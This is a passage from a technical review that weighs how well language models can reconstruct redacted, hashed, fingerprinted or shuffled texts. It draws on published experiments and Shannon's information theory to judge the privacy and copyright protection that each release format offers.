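| Names, dates and similar details in biographies | Infilling model | 6.3% correct |
| Direct identifiers in court judgments | Infilling model | 0% correct |

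The rows come from different tests with different scoring, so only large differences mean much. Names are hard to recover partly because a full name is several tokens long and an exact match requires all of them. When Charpentier and Lison instead measured the share of the model's tokens that appeared in the original, the score for biographies was 12.2%.

Redaction also removes names more thoroughly than most text releases do. Someone who anonymises a document tries to remove every mention of a person, so that the rest of the text cannot supply the name. A novel with ten words missing in every 200 still contains nearly every mention of its main characters. A model could often restore a character's name by copying it from the previous page, so the low scores on redacted documents are probably a poor guide to how well it would recover these names, and a better guide to details that a book mentions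 once, such as an address.

### Fluent text can still be wrong

A reconstruction can read well and still have the wrong words. Gusain and Leith (2024), in *Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text*, give the example "he was stationed at singapore" with the last word hidden. They used BART, an older model trained to repair damaged text, and its top five suggestions were "the", a colon, "Gettysburg", "Ft." and "Knox". Some of these make reasonable sentences, but none is correct.

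Gusain and Leith hid between 0% and 100% of the eligible words in five datasets: two of news articles and one each of food reviews, film reviews and medical texts. For each redacted text, they took BART's 100 best reconstructions and used a program to estimate how many were gibberish. Separately, they trained a simple classifier to guess the category of the redacted text, such as whether a film review was positive or a medical text was about cancer.

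When less than about 20% of the words were missing, almost none of the reconstructions were gibberish and the classifier was usually right. Above about 80%, nearly all were gibberish and the classifier did no better than chance. When only "singapore" was left of the example sentence, BART's best suggestion was "Singapore singapore". Between those levels, the share of gibberish rose as the classifier's accuracy fell. Gusain and Leith suggest that publishers could use the gibberish score to decide how much to redact.

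That might work for hiding the topic of a text, but the experiment didn't measure how many of the original words BART recovered. Gibberish scores below 20% therefore don't show that BART could restore the texts. Scores above 80% are somewhat more informative, since a model that produces nonsense is unlikely to be restoring whole sentences. A stronger model might still write sensible text where BART fails.

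The percentages are also hard to transfer to other texts. Gusain and Leith mostly avoided hiding common words like "the", because hiding those does little to conceal a topic. So 20% of the eligible words is less than 20% of the text, and the remaining function words helped BART keep its sentences grammatical. A publisher who blanks out words at random would hide many function words too and conceal less of the topic at the same percentage.

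### Longer gaps: ancient inscriptions

Some of the most careful tests on gaps longer than a single token come from efforts to restore missing text in damaged inscriptions. In *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks*, Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2022) describe Ithaca, a neural network they trained on Greek inscriptions. They hid one to ten characters of undamaged text, so that they knew the right answer, and compared Ithaca with an earlier model, Pythia, and with two experts on inscriptions. The experts could search the training texts for similar wording. In another part of the test, experts also had Ithaca's 20 best suggestions.

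| Who restored the text | First choice correct | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 25.3% | 59.6% |
| Pythia | 32.6% | 47.0% |
| Ithaca alone | 61.8% | 26.3% |
| Experts with Ithaca's suggestions | 71.7% | 18.3% |

Ithaca's top 20 suggestions included the right answer 78.3% of the time, so the experts probably found it in most of the cases where it was listed. They can use historical knowledge that the model lacks and reject suggestions that make no sense.

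People who want to restore a withheld text could combine a model and a human reader in the same way. If choosing the best suggestion for each gap took one minute, a full-time worker would need about 40 years to fill COCA's five million gaps. A 100,000-word novel with gaps of this kind would have only 500, which is about a day's work. The method works only if the correct answer is among the suggestions, and that is much less likely for ten missing words than for ten missing characters.

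Google DeepMind later developed Aeneas, which restores Latin inscriptions. According to Google DeepMind (2025), its top 20 suggestions include the right answer for 73% of gaps of up to ten characters. When the length of the gap is unknown, the figure falls to 58%. Smithsonian Magazine reported both numbers as accuracy, so readers could mistake them for first-guess scores. The comparable figure for Ithaca is 78.3%, rather than its first-guess score of 61.8%, although the two models work on different languages.

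The drop from 73% to 58% suggests that publishers should mark each gap with a single placeholder, whatever its length. This won't help much if the rule for removing words is public, because anyone who knows how COCA was altered knows the length of every gap.

Ten characters is also only a word or two. A ten-word gap in English is about 55 characters long, counting spaces, which is far longer than any gap in these tests. McGovern and colleagues' accuracy on papyri fell when they included gaps of up to 20 characters, and it would probably be lower still at 55, except where the text is formulaic.

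Inscriptions are often formulaic, since decrees and dedications repeat the same titles and phrases. To get more training text for Ithaca, Assael and colleagues kept the wording that earlier scholars had proposed for damaged passages, so the model learned partly from guesses.

Aeneas uses the repetition by retrieving inscriptions with similar wording or origins and using them to guess what is missing. Scimex's *AI could help us decipher fragmented ancient texts* reports a trial in which 23 historians found Aeneas's suggestions about context useful in 90% of cases. Historians who worked with Aeneas also restored texts better than those who worked alone.

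### Why a related document can help more than a better model

Charpentier and Lison systematically tested the effect of related documents to check how well redaction protects privacy. Their software searches a collection for the 100 documents most similar to the redacted one. It divides these into passages of about 600 characters and ranks them by how likely they are to contain the answer for a particular gap. The infilling model then reads the top one or two passages, together with 200 characters on either side of the gap, and writes an answer. The software inserts the answer and moves to another gap, chosen at random, until all are filled.

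They ran the test on biographies, court judgments and clinical notes about invented patients, with four collections of documents. The table shows the share of missing items that the 335-million-parameter model restored exactly, using one retrieved passage per gap.

| Documents available | Biographies | Court judgments | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 0.8% | 18.3% |
| General background | 7.6% | 11.3% | 18.9% |
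| Background and the other original documents | 9.6% | 14.3% | 42.3% |
| All of these and the original itself | 80.1% | 66.0% | 90.9% |

The improvement depends on how closely the documents relate to the gap. For the biographies, the general background was the rest of English Wikipedia, and it hardly helped. For the court judgments, the background included three articles that a language model had written for each test case, which may be why the score rose so much. For the clinical notes, other notes more than doubled the score, probably because many patients had several notes with the same details. The patients' records made almost no difference, even though they contained many of the facts. The records were in a format meant for software, and the researchers suspect that their system had trouble finding the relevant parts.

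Charpentier and Lison also tested a version of Mistral with 12 billion parameters, about 36 times as many as the small model. On court judgments with no background documents, Mistral restored 0.9% of the items exactly, compared with 0.8% for the small model. With background documents, the small model restored 11.3%. The comparison between models doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the researchers had trained only the small model for the task. Mistral also came closer than its exact matches suggest, since 25% of the tokens in its answers without documents appeared in the original, compared with 6% for the small model.

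Conditional entropy explains this. Suppose the last word is missing from the sentence "The applicant lives in the German city of Aachen". Germany has about 80 cities with more than 100,000 people, and nothing in the sentence favours Aachen over the others. Even a perfect model could do little better than guess a large city such as Berlin. If a newspaper article about the case mentions Aachen, a small model that finds the article can copy the name. A better model uses the information it has more effectively, but it cannot supply a fact missing from both its input and its training.

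Finding the right passage is often the harder part. When the software used the rest of Wikipedia as background, 53% of the details missing from the biographies appeared somewhere in the 100 documents it retrieved. When the retrieved text did contain the answer, the top-ranked passage included it only 10.6% of the time. A current AI agent that can search the web, read the results and search again would probably do considerably better than this 2025 system.

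The last row of the table matters more for privacy than for copyright. A hospital keeps its original notes secret, whereas anyone can buy a published novel, and someone who has the novel doesn't need a model to restore it. The row above, where the original is missing but related texts are available, is a more realistic comparison for books. Reviews, study guides and online excerpts may quote the missing sentence. Other novels in the same series may help with names and settings, but they're unlikely to contain the exact words.

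### Texts that the models may already have seen

A model that memorised a book in training could fill in the hidden words from memory, and most of these experiments don't rule this out. Charpentier and Lison warn that their biographies and court judgments are freely available online, so the models may have seen them before the test. For the court judgments, though, the effect can only have been small, because the models restored less than 1% of the missing details when given no documents. Either they had not memorised the judgments or they could not use what they had memorised.

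Gusain and Leith kept their test texts out of the topic classifier's training data, but BART had already been trained on a large amount of text. If that included some of the same film reviews or news articles, they may have been easier for BART to reconstruct. It is hard to tell how much difference this would have made, because Gusain and Leith measured gibberish rather than exact recovery.

In other tests, memorization is less likely to explain the results. Krishna assigned each story or news article to either training or testing, but divided Wikipedia by paragraph, so a model could train on one paragraph of an article and be tested on another. That may have helped with names, but it could not have given the model the missing paragraph. Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues tested their models partly on answers that GPT-4o had written for the purpose, so memory is an unlikely explanation for the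 high scores on function words.

Assael and colleagues removed 9,441 duplicates from the collection, then tested Ithaca on a separate set of 7,811 inscriptions. These inscriptions still share stock phrases with the training texts, which makes the scores less useful for predicting how much of a modern novel could be recovered.

Tests on unseen text can underestimate the risk for a famous book, which may appear many times in a model's training data, in full or in quotations. If a publisher plans to release a well-known novel with gaps, the recovery rate from an obscure or newly written text is more like a minimum than a prediction of how much of the novel could be recovered.

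## Sharing a novel as hashed words: a test with a masked language model

In the experiments so far, a missing word left at most a blank of known length. Some researchers instead publish a short code for every word of a book, so that anyone who owns the book can match their copy to the codes. Each code reveals a little about its word, so a masked language model can use the code to check a guess.

Hashing the words of a novel is meant to let researchers share their annotations of it. A researcher who has labelled every person and place in a recent novel may want others to use the labels, but they are useless without the words, which copyright prevents the researcher from publishing. *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing*, by Arthur Amalvy and colleagues, describes how researchers usually deal with this. Many annotate only old books (the newest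 novel in LitBank, an annotated collection of English fiction, dates from 1922), so software trained on those books may do worse on modern ones. Others publish only the opening chapters, ask each author for permission, or keep the texts to themselves.

### Codes in place of words

A hash function turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, similar texts give unrelated codes, and nobody knows a practical way to calculate the text from the code. SHA-256, a widely used standard, produces 64 hexadecimal characters (0 to 9 and a to f).

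Hashing a novel word by word protects it poorly, though, because anyone can hash a whole dictionary and look up each code. For *Serial Speakers*, Bost, Labatut and Linarès (2020) annotated 161 episodes of *Breaking Bad*, *Game of Thrones* and *House of Cards*, with about 700,000 tokens of dialogue. To make this kind of lookup harder, they replaced each token in the public version with the first three characters of its hash. Three hexadecimal characters allow only 4,096 codes, so many English words share each code and a lookup no longer identifies a single word.

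A user who has subtitle files for the series runs the same function on them and lines up the two sequences of codes. Using publicly available subtitles, Bost and colleagues recovered the three series' dialogue with average word error rates of 1.6%, 0.4% and 0.2%. Most errors were words missing from the subtitles. Full 64-character codes gave exactly the same error rates, because two words with the same short code rarely occur close enough together to disrupt the alignment.

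Amalvy, Bost, Labatut and their colleagues extended the method to any text with labeled tokens and released it as a program called novelshare. They also added ways to handle differences between the creator's copy of the text and the user's, including one that uses a masked language model.

### Matching two editions

Two copies of a novel rarely contain exactly the same tokens. Publishers correct misprints and modernise spelling, scanning introduces errors, and programs split words differently. Suppose the creator's copy reads "The old captain lowered the sails before the storm" and the user's reads "The captain lowred the sails just before the storm". The user's copy lacks "old", has "lowred" for "lowered", and has an extra "just".

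The program looks for the longest run of codes that the two copies share, then does the same with the text before and after that run, and so on. It assumes that matching codes mean matching words, which would be risky for a single two-character code because there are only 256 of them. But if all codes were equally common, ten in a row would match by accident only about once in 10²⁴ attempts, so the neighbouring words resolve nearly all the ambiguous matches.

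The program can simply ignore "just", because the creator has no label for it. The other two differences leave the creator's codes for "old" and "lowered" without a partner. Four repair strategies try to find one, and the full pipeline applies them in this order:

- *Retokenize* splits or joins the user's words. If the creator has "runner" and "up" where the user has "runner-up", a different split makes the codes match.
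- *MLM* puts a mask token in the gap and has ModernBERT predict the most likely word. The program keeps the word only if its hash matches the creator's code.
- *Case* tries capital and small letters, which have different hashes.
- *Propagate* looks for places where the program has already matched the same code, and fills the gap with the word that it matched most often there.

Amalvy and colleagues put the strategies with the fewest false corrections first, because later strategies do not revise earlier corrections. Propagation comes last because it makes the most mistakes. For example, if "old" shares its code with a more common word in the same novel, propagation inserts that word where "old" belongs.

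### Three novels in nine editions

The researchers tested the method on three out-of-copyright novels. For each one, they used the earliest edition as the creator's copy and two later or heavily edited versions as the user's copies.

| Novel | Creator's edition | Close edition | Distant edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein* | 1818 | 1823, minor changes | 1831, revised by Mary Shelley, with the first chapter expanded and split in two |
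| *Moby Dick* | 1851, United States | 1988 scholarly edition | 1851, United Kingdom, censored, without chapter 25 and the epilogue |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 1813 | 1817 | 1894, modernised |

The full pipeline aligned between 98.7% and 99.79% of tokens correctly with the close editions, but got up to about 8% wrong with the distant editions. These results are for two-character codes, which Amalvy and colleagues chose as a compromise between accurate alignment and protection.

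They also added, deleted or replaced up to 20% of the tokens in the creator's editions. Added words did little harm because the program can skip them. In a simulation of bad scanning that garbled 20% of the words, the pipeline got only 6.66% of tokens wrong.

In a separate test on an annotated copy of *Moby Dick*, the pipeline made errors on 0.82% of all tokens but on 3.52% of entities, such as people and places. The scoring explains only part of this gap. A name counted as lost if any of its tokens was wrong, but if errors were independent and no more common in names than in other words, a two-token name would be affected only 1.6% of the time. Even when the researchers counted a name as lost only if every token was wrong, the figure was 2.93%. Anyone using the labels to study characters should therefore expect more errors than the overall figure suggests.

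### What the language model adds

Nearly all the aligned words behind the 99% figure came from the user's own copy of the book, not from the language model. When that copy was identical to the creator's text, the program matched every label, leaving no words for the model to restore.

The model can help only where the editions differ. In those places, propagation removed the most errors and the model the second most, while the retokenize and case strategies had very small effects. Combining all four gave the best results. The model was by far the slowest, taking almost three hours for the British *Moby Dick*, compared with one to two minutes for each of the other strategies.

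The experiment is therefore a weak test of how well a masked model can restore a novel, but it does show how useful a code is for checking the model's guesses. Suppose that the model's first guess is right 40% of the time. A wrong guess matches a two-character code by chance once in 256 attempts, so the program would accept the right word in 40% of gaps and a wrong word in about 0.2%. More than 99% of the accepted words would be correct, compared with about 91% with one-character codes and 40% without codes. These figures are invented, but they fit the finding that the MLM strategy produced few false corrections.

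A window of 32 tokens gave the best results for all but one of the editions, and wider windows generally led to more errors. This is surprising, because ModernBERT can process far longer passages and extra context usually helps a little. Amalvy and colleagues do not explain the result. The user's text may contain other mistakes nearby, or the smaller version of ModernBERT, which they used, may make poor use of distant text in this task. The text that helped the model was the sentence or two around each gap, so a short excerpt would provide nearly all the context this method could use.

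The choice of novels also makes the model's contribution hard to interpret. *Frankenstein*, *Moby Dick* and *Pride and Prejudice* are free on many websites, and ModernBERT may well have been trained on them, so it could have filled some gaps from memorized text. A negative control would need a novel published in two editions after the model's training ended, which would be hard but not impossible to find.

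### Can an attacker confirm a guess?

Amalvy and colleagues measured protection by counting collisions, which are other words with the same code. In the novels they used, a one-character code had 1,907 collisions on average, a two-character code had 118, and a three-character code had 6.45. These averages fit a vocabulary of about 30,500 distinct tokens spread evenly over the codes. An attacker who looks up a two-character code therefore finds more than a hundred candidates, and the researchers argue that the attacker cannot confirm which one is correct without the original text.

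This is true of a word in isolation. But suppose the attacker knows the rest of "The captain lowered the … before the storm", and that "sails", "eleven", "whereupon", "theological" and a hundred or so other words share the missing word's code. Only one or two would make sense in the sentence.

A calculation that is not in the paper shows roughly how much this matters. If the context leaves 50 plausible words, there are 49 candidates besides the true word. Each has a 1 in 256 chance of sharing the true word's two-character code, because hash codes are unrelated to meaning. An average of about 0.2 other candidates (49/256) therefore share the code. The table compares this with the collision counts. The last two columns are calculated this way, and only the third comes from the experiment.

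| Characters kept | Possible codes | Collisions in the whole vocabulary | Rivals with the same code, out of 49 | Chance that no rival has the same code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1,907 | 3.1 | 4% |
| 2 | 256 | 118 | 0.19 | 83% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 6.45 | 0.01 | 99% |

The result does not depend much on the number 50. Shannon's estimates for English imply that the preceding text leaves the equivalent of 10 to 140 equally likely words. With 140, an average of 0.54 wrong words would share the true word's two-character code, and the code would still identify the true word 58% of the time. The two-character code carries at most 8 bits of information, and the context leaves an average of 3.3 to 7.2 bits of uncertainty. A one-character code carries at most 4 bits, so it would often leave several sensible words.

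Averages hide the words that are difficult to recover. If 5,000 surnames could fill a gap, about 20 of them would share the true surname's code, and the sentence might not make any of them more likely than the others. But a main character's surname appears hundreds of times, always with the same code, and each appearance adds some context. A surname that appears once is much harder to recover, as is an invented word that nobody would think to guess.

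The MLM strategy uses a hash to confirm a guess, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that an attacker cannot do so. Amalvy and colleagues reply that a matching hash does not guarantee the right word, and that the model works only when the user knows the surrounding text. The second point is much stronger than the first, which is correct but weak because false matches are rare.

### Unicity distance

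The codes resemble a cipher, and Shannon worked out how much coded text it takes to determine a message. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), he called this amount the unicity distance, and showed that it is approximately

U = H(K) / D

H(K) is the uncertainty about the key, the secret setting of the cipher. D is the redundancy of the language, meaning how many fewer bits of entropy it has per letter than random letters do. Each letter of coded text can eliminate wrong keys, because most wrong keys would decode the text into something that is not English. The more redundant the language, the fewer letters it takes to eliminate them.

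In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another. There are 26! possible keys (about 4 × 10²⁶), so the key entropy H(K) is 88 bits. Random letters carry 4.7 bits each and English letters about 1.3, so the redundancy D is about 3.4 bits per letter and the unicity distance U is about 26 letters. Shannon put it at around 30, and noted that people could usually find several solutions to a 20-letter message but almost never more than one to a 30-letter message.

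He also worked through a smaller example, a cipher with 26 keys that shifts every letter by the same number of places. The message began "creas", from the middle of "increases". After three letters, four of the 26 decipherments were still reasonably likely. After four letters, the wrong decipherment "pern" had a probability of 63%, and the correct one, "crea", had 37%. After five letters, only the correct decipherment remained.

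Novelshare differs from these ciphers because it has no key. Every user must be able to calculate the codes from their own copy, so the function has to be public. Shannon pointed out that a cipher with only one possible key "has no secrecy", since anyone can reverse it. Full-length hashes of single words would have almost no secrecy either. Truncating the hashes adds some only by discarding information, so that several words share the same code.

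A longer text rules out wrong keys but not these collisions, because each code depends only on its own word. Suppose, for simplicity, that ten consecutive words each have 50 plausible choices and that no word influences the next. There are then about 10¹⁷ possible passages, and the two-character codes rule out all but about six on average, including the original. The codes alone would single out the original only about 15% of the time. In a real passage, the other words would often make one of the six more likely than the rest, but a few doubtful words would probably remain in every chapter.

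By this reasoning, two-character codes and a good knowledge of English would determine most of a novel. This conclusion concerns what Shannon called theoretical secrecy, which assumes the attacker has unlimited time. Practical secrecy depends on how much work it takes to find the solution, which can differ enormously between two systems with the same unicity distance.

### Starting with nothing but codes

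The calculation with 50 plausible words assumes that the attacker can already read the text around the gap. In a novelshare release, the creator has replaced every word with a code, so the attacker starts with no readable text. A language model that can fill one gap in a correct sentence may help little when every word is hidden. The masking experiments support this, since errors rose steeply as more of the neighbouring words were masked.

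The codes give some information even without context, because some words are much more common than others. In many texts, word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law: the second most common word occurs about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. If the 30,500 tokens followed this law exactly, the most common words for each two-character code would together make up about 51% of the running text on average. The share would be 27% for one-character codes and 76% for three-character codes. These percentages are also calculations, not results from the paper.

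So codes can average 118 collisions each even though about 51% of the words in the book are the most likely word for their code. The average counts "the" and "harpooneer" equally, although "the" occurs thousands of times and "harpooneer" only occasionally. But most of that 51% would be articles, prepositions, common verbs and commas, which tell a reader little about the story. The reader also couldn't tell from the codes which words were right.

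Besides the codes, the release contains labels that may show which tokens are people or places. Amalvy and colleagues also advise creators to name the exact edition so that users can find it. Any passage quoted in a review or memorised by a language model would then provide readable context for the words next to it.

Amalvy and colleagues argue that someone who applied their method without a very similar copy would end up with a text very different from the original. They conclude that reconstruction is not feasible in practice, which in their view is all that copyright law requires. Reconstruction may be infeasible with their program, which they designed to fail when the user's text is too different. But they report no experiment in which anybody tried to recover a text from the codes alone, with their program or any other. The 8% error rate for distant editions doesn't show how well such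 an attempt would work, because those users still had most of the novel.

### Attacks on other hashed texts

The closest published attack was on hashed search queries. In 2006, AOL released more than 20 million of its users' searches, and journalists soon identified some of the people behind them. One proposal for safer releases was to hash every word of every query. Kumar, Novak and colleagues (2007) tested this on Yahoo searches in *On Anonymizing Query Logs via Token-based Hashing*. They used two sets of about 3 million queries from different weeks, one hashed and one readable. They compared which codes appeared together in the hashed set with which words appeared together in the readable set.

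The method found the right word for 99% of the 1,000 most common codes and 68% of the 16,000 most common. Both figures exclude codes whose word was not among the most common words of the readable set. Some errors were words with related meanings, such as "getaway" for "retreat" and "fireplace" for "furnace". The method mostly failed to recover numbers and other words that rarely occur in recognisable contexts. Kumar and colleagues also found that word frequencies alone were far from enough to identify the words.

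It is hard to say whether a hashed novel would be easier or harder to decode than the search data. The attack on the search data used no information about the hash function, whereas anyone can calculate novelshare's code for any word. Queries are also short and do not form sentences, so they contain less context than a novel. On the other hand, each word in the search data had its own full-length code. When more than a hundred words share a code, an attacker sees only a mixture of the contexts in which those words appear. A novel of 100,000 words is also much smaller than a set of 3 million queries, although an attacker could learn the patterns of English from other books.

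More recent evidence seems to point the other way. *AlienLM* (2026) describes a system that disguises text by secretly swapping each token in a model's vocabulary for another. An observer who compared token frequencies with those of public texts recovered fewer than 0.01% of the tokens. This agrees with what Kumar and colleagues found about frequencies, and it shows how much a secret mapping helps, but Novelshare cannot have such a mapping. The observer also did not use the order of the tokens. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026), which treats a similar disguise as a substitution cipher, describes an attack that uses token order. A language model trains on pairs of readable and coded texts and learns to recognise words from the pattern in which their codes recur.

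### Formats that reveal less

Hashing several words together makes the hashes harder to reverse. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) considers this for a system in which an inspector sees hashes of a language model's output but should not be able to read the output itself. The paper assumes that only about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, in which case a single specialised chip could recover any sensible sequence of fewer than seven tokens from its hash in less than a month. It therefore recommends hashing at least ten tokens together.

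The same change would make annotations harder to share. If 1% of the tokens in a user's edition differ from the creator's, about 10% of ten-token groups contain a difference, and one difference changes the code for the whole group. An extra word would also shift the boundaries of the groups after it, unless the creator started a new group at each sentence. Short codes for single words tolerate differences between editions well because each word has its own code, but this also lets an attacker test each word separately.

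In *Sharing is Caring*, Arnold and Jäschke publish a "fingerprint" of the text instead of hashes. Underscores replace most of the letters, while spaces, digits and punctuation remain. In their example, "Some text with an annotated quote." becomes "S___ _ex_ ___h __ __no_____ q____." Two characters in every seven stay visible. A user then aligns a scanned copy with the fingerprint to put the annotations back in place.

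They tested the method on 93 scholarly articles about two German novellas, leaving out one that was too long to process. When the footnotes were in the same order in both versions, the reconstructed texts were 94.9% to 96.3% similar to the originals, character by character. The number of visible letters made little difference. Even when only the spaces were visible, the similarity was at least 93.8%. As with novelshare, the text in these results came from the user's own copy.

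Arnold and Jäschke state that nobody can recreate meaningful parts of the text from the fingerprint alone, but they did not test this. With two visible characters in every seven, many words would be easy to guess. For example, "__no_____" fits few English words besides "annotated", and the rest of the sentence would rule out most of those. The version with only spaces reveals much less. Since few words are longer than 16 letters, a word's length carries at most about 4 bits, half as much as a two-character hash can.

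Lengths alone can reveal some texts. *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024) reports that several AI assistants sent their replies one token at a time, in encrypted packets whose size depended on the number of characters in the token. An eavesdropper could work out the length of each token and infer the reply from the sequence of lengths. Chatbot replies are easier to infer than most fiction because they contain many stock phrases. A publisher who wants to share a novel's annotations in this way should still keep only the spaces, since this hardly affects the alignment.

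## Reconstruction from shuffled words, word counts and embeddings

Hashing a novel hides the spelling of its words but keeps their order. A publisher can instead leave the words readable and hide their positions by shuffling them, counting them, or listing the short phrases in which they occur. Another option is to replace each word with numbers from a language model. These formats leave little or no running text from which a model could infer a missing word, so how much of the text can be recovered depends almost entirely on how much the side information reveals.

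### How much a shuffle hides

Ten different words can stand in about 3.6 million orders. Picking the right one takes 21.8 bits, or 2.2 bits per word. Twenty words have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, which makes 61 bits, or 3.1 per word. Shuffling in larger blocks therefore hides more about each word. (Repeated words lower these figures a little, because swapping two copies of "the" changes nothing.)

If the publisher shuffles the whole book at once, only the word counts remain. Suppose a novel of 100,000 words uses 10,000 different ones. Picking each of these from a vocabulary of 30,000 takes about 15 bits, and giving its count takes about 5, so the table of word counts contains at most about 200,000 bits. By Shannon's estimate of 3.3 to 7.2 bits per word, the novel itself contains 330,000 to 720,000. At least 130,000 bits are missing, and no model could infer them without having memorized the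 book.

For a block of ten words, the same estimate gives 33 to 72 bits, and shuffling hides at most 22 of them. The safety of a shuffled text therefore depends heavily on block size.

### Searching for the likeliest order

A language model gives every sentence a probability, so it can help restore word order without special training. The simplest method is to score every possible order and keep the most likely one. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021), Malkin, Lanka and colleagues tried this with the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They shuffled the last few tokens of 50-token passages and left the earlier ones in place. The true order scored highest 98.5% of the time with two shuffled tokens and 83% of the time with seven, which have 5,040 possible orders.

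The passages came from a copy of GPT-2's training data, so memorization may have raised these scores. The model also had the correct text before each block. Someone restoring a whole book would have to rely on the model's earlier guesses, and a wrong order in one block could cause errors in the next. Even with 83% of blocks ordered correctly, a novel of 100,000 tokens split into blocks of seven would have about 2,400 wrong blocks.

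Longer sentences have too many possible word orders to score them all, so Malkin and colleagues wrote a search program. It starts with a random order, cuts the sentence into a few pieces, rearranges them, and keeps the change if GPT-2 gives the new version a higher probability. It then repeats this with different cuts. In a test on *Wall Street Journal* articles, the program scored about 28,000 orders per sentence on average.

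They measured the results with BLEU, which scores a text from 0 to 100 by how many of its short word sequences match the original. Identical texts score 100. The table shows the scores for sentences without internal punctuation.

| Words in the sentence | Wikipedia | Yelp reviews | Scientific abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | 77.4 | 81.5 | 75.0 |
| 10–19 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 51.6 |
| 20–29 | 51.9 | 51.3 | 37.0 |
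| 40–49 | 31.4 | 24.7 | 23.1 |

A reconstruction with a BLEU score of 50 can still be wrong. When three people compared 250 of the reconstructed Wikipedia sentences with the originals, only 47 were identical. Among sentences of fewer than 20 words, though, more than half had the same or a similar meaning.

The most likely word order isn't always the one the author chose. In the newspaper test, GPT-2 gave the reconstructed sentences a slightly higher average probability than the originals, so a longer search with the same model would hardly have helped. In one Wikipedia sentence, an essay by Mao Zedong furthered a thesis of Marx and Lenin, but the reconstruction had Marx and Lenin furthering a thesis of Mao's. A model with better knowledge of history would probably have avoided this mistake. But if a novelist writes that a scared mouse chased a hungry cat, a model with better knowledge of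 cats would give the wrong order an even higher probability.

### Training a model to undo the shuffle

The alternative to searching is to train a model on many pairs of shuffled and original sentences. Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language Re-generation*, using GPT-2 models and 100,000 pairs per dataset. They compared three kinds of scrambling on transcribed speech, with test sentences averaging about 12 words, and on books from Project Gutenberg, with test sentences averaging about 47. The table shows how many sentences the models restored exactly.

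| Kind of scrambling | Short sentences | Long sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed from a random point onwards | 29% | 52% |
| Shuffled within groups of three | 17% | 25% |
| Shuffled across the whole sentence | 23% | 1% |

Longer sentences improved reconstruction when some of the original word order survived, but ruined it when none did. This fits the calculation above, since a full shuffle removes more information per word from longer sentences.

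The results for short sentences are odder, because the models restored the original order less often when words were shuffled only within groups of three than when the whole sentence was shuffled. Shuffling within groups should be far easier to undo, since it leaves a 12-word sentence with only 1,296 possible orders instead of 479 million. The models' scores must therefore have been well below what the text allows, at least for the groups of three. One reason is that Mohammadi and colleagues used models trained only on scrambled English, because they wanted to study how a model recovers structure without already knowing normal English. Someone trying to restore a book would have no reason to avoid models trained on normal English.

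They also measured dependency length, the distance between grammatically related words. In "the captain who owned the boat slept", the verb "slept" is five words away from its subject. When the models restored short sentences from groups of three, the average distance fell from 2.49 words in the speakers' originals to 2.28. If the same happens with novels, a reconstruction will lose some of the author's long, winding sentences, which may be the most original part of the style.

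When long sentences were fully shuffled, the reconstructions had normal-looking dependency lengths, but almost none were correct. Mohammadi and colleagues call this output fluent but unfaithful. "Fluent" seems too strong, because standard GPT-2 gave the output from full shuffling a perplexity of 1,398, compared with 129 for real text.

To address the copyright question, Du, Ackerschewski and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstructing Shuffled Text*, fine-tuned a large language model to reconstruct source texts from derived text formats. They describe the results as mixed but mostly unsuccessful. In an earlier experiment, cited by Iacino and colleagues, Du could not reconstruct even a very short text after its words had been scrambled. Du and colleagues hope their result will encourage scholars to publish more texts in these formats.

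The result suggests that restoring a shuffled text takes more than an afternoon with an ordinary language model. It is weaker evidence that a determined person would fail, because a different model or a search like Malkin's might succeed. A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to the text. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) points out that a model may have trouble following the instruction to restore a sentence even if it can work out what the sentence means. The paper therefore also tests whether models can answer questions about a scrambled passage.

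### Would a current model do better?

Larger versions of GPT-2 did somewhat better in Malkin and colleagues' newspaper test. The BLEU score rose from 50.0 with the smallest standard version to 54.6 with one about six times as large. The largest version scored 53.6, but they ran its search with different settings, so that score is not strictly comparable. Taken alone, these modest gains would suggest that even a very large model might get many sentences wrong.

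But besides being larger than GPT-2, today's models were trained on far more text, encode more facts, and can try several word orders and check each against the list of words. *Unnatural Error Correction* found that GPT-4 could already restore sentences almost perfectly when the letters within each word were scrambled. That task is easier in one respect, because the words stay in place and most long anagrams have only one solution. Still, GPT-2's performance on scrambled text would have been a poor basis for predicting GPT-4's.

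Newer tests of word order may not answer the question either. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (He, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed four-character Chinese expressions, because longer sentences often have several valid orders and software cannot easily score them. Four characters have at most 24 orders, and a model may have memorized the expression. The scoring problem matters less for copyright, where the aim is to recover the author's own wording and a different valid sentence counts as a failure.

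On balance, the old results are a poor guide to small blocks, though a better one to large blocks. GPT-2 could already restore most blocks of seven tokens, and a publisher should assume that a current model would do better. It is hard to say without a new test how well a current model would restore blocks of 20 words, as in the *Effi Briest* example from Schöch and colleagues. A whole novel in random order is probably safe from inference with any model, because the release does not contain the information needed to reconstruct the text.

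### What shuffled text is still good for

Shuffling is only worthwhile if the text remains useful for research. Hessel and Schofield (2021), in *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, found that it often does. On QNLI, a task in which a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, shuffling reduced BERT's performance by only 4%. They also simulated releasing sensitive documents as unordered words, and BERT classified these nearly as well as the full text in three tasks.

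Malkin and colleagues found a larger loss on QNLI. Their BERT models, trained on normal text, fell from 90.7% to 74.8% accuracy when the words in the test sentences were shuffled. Accuracy recovered to 86.4% after the search program put the words into a likely order. So a scholar can make a shuffled text more useful by partly reconstructing it, even if many of the sentences are still wrong.

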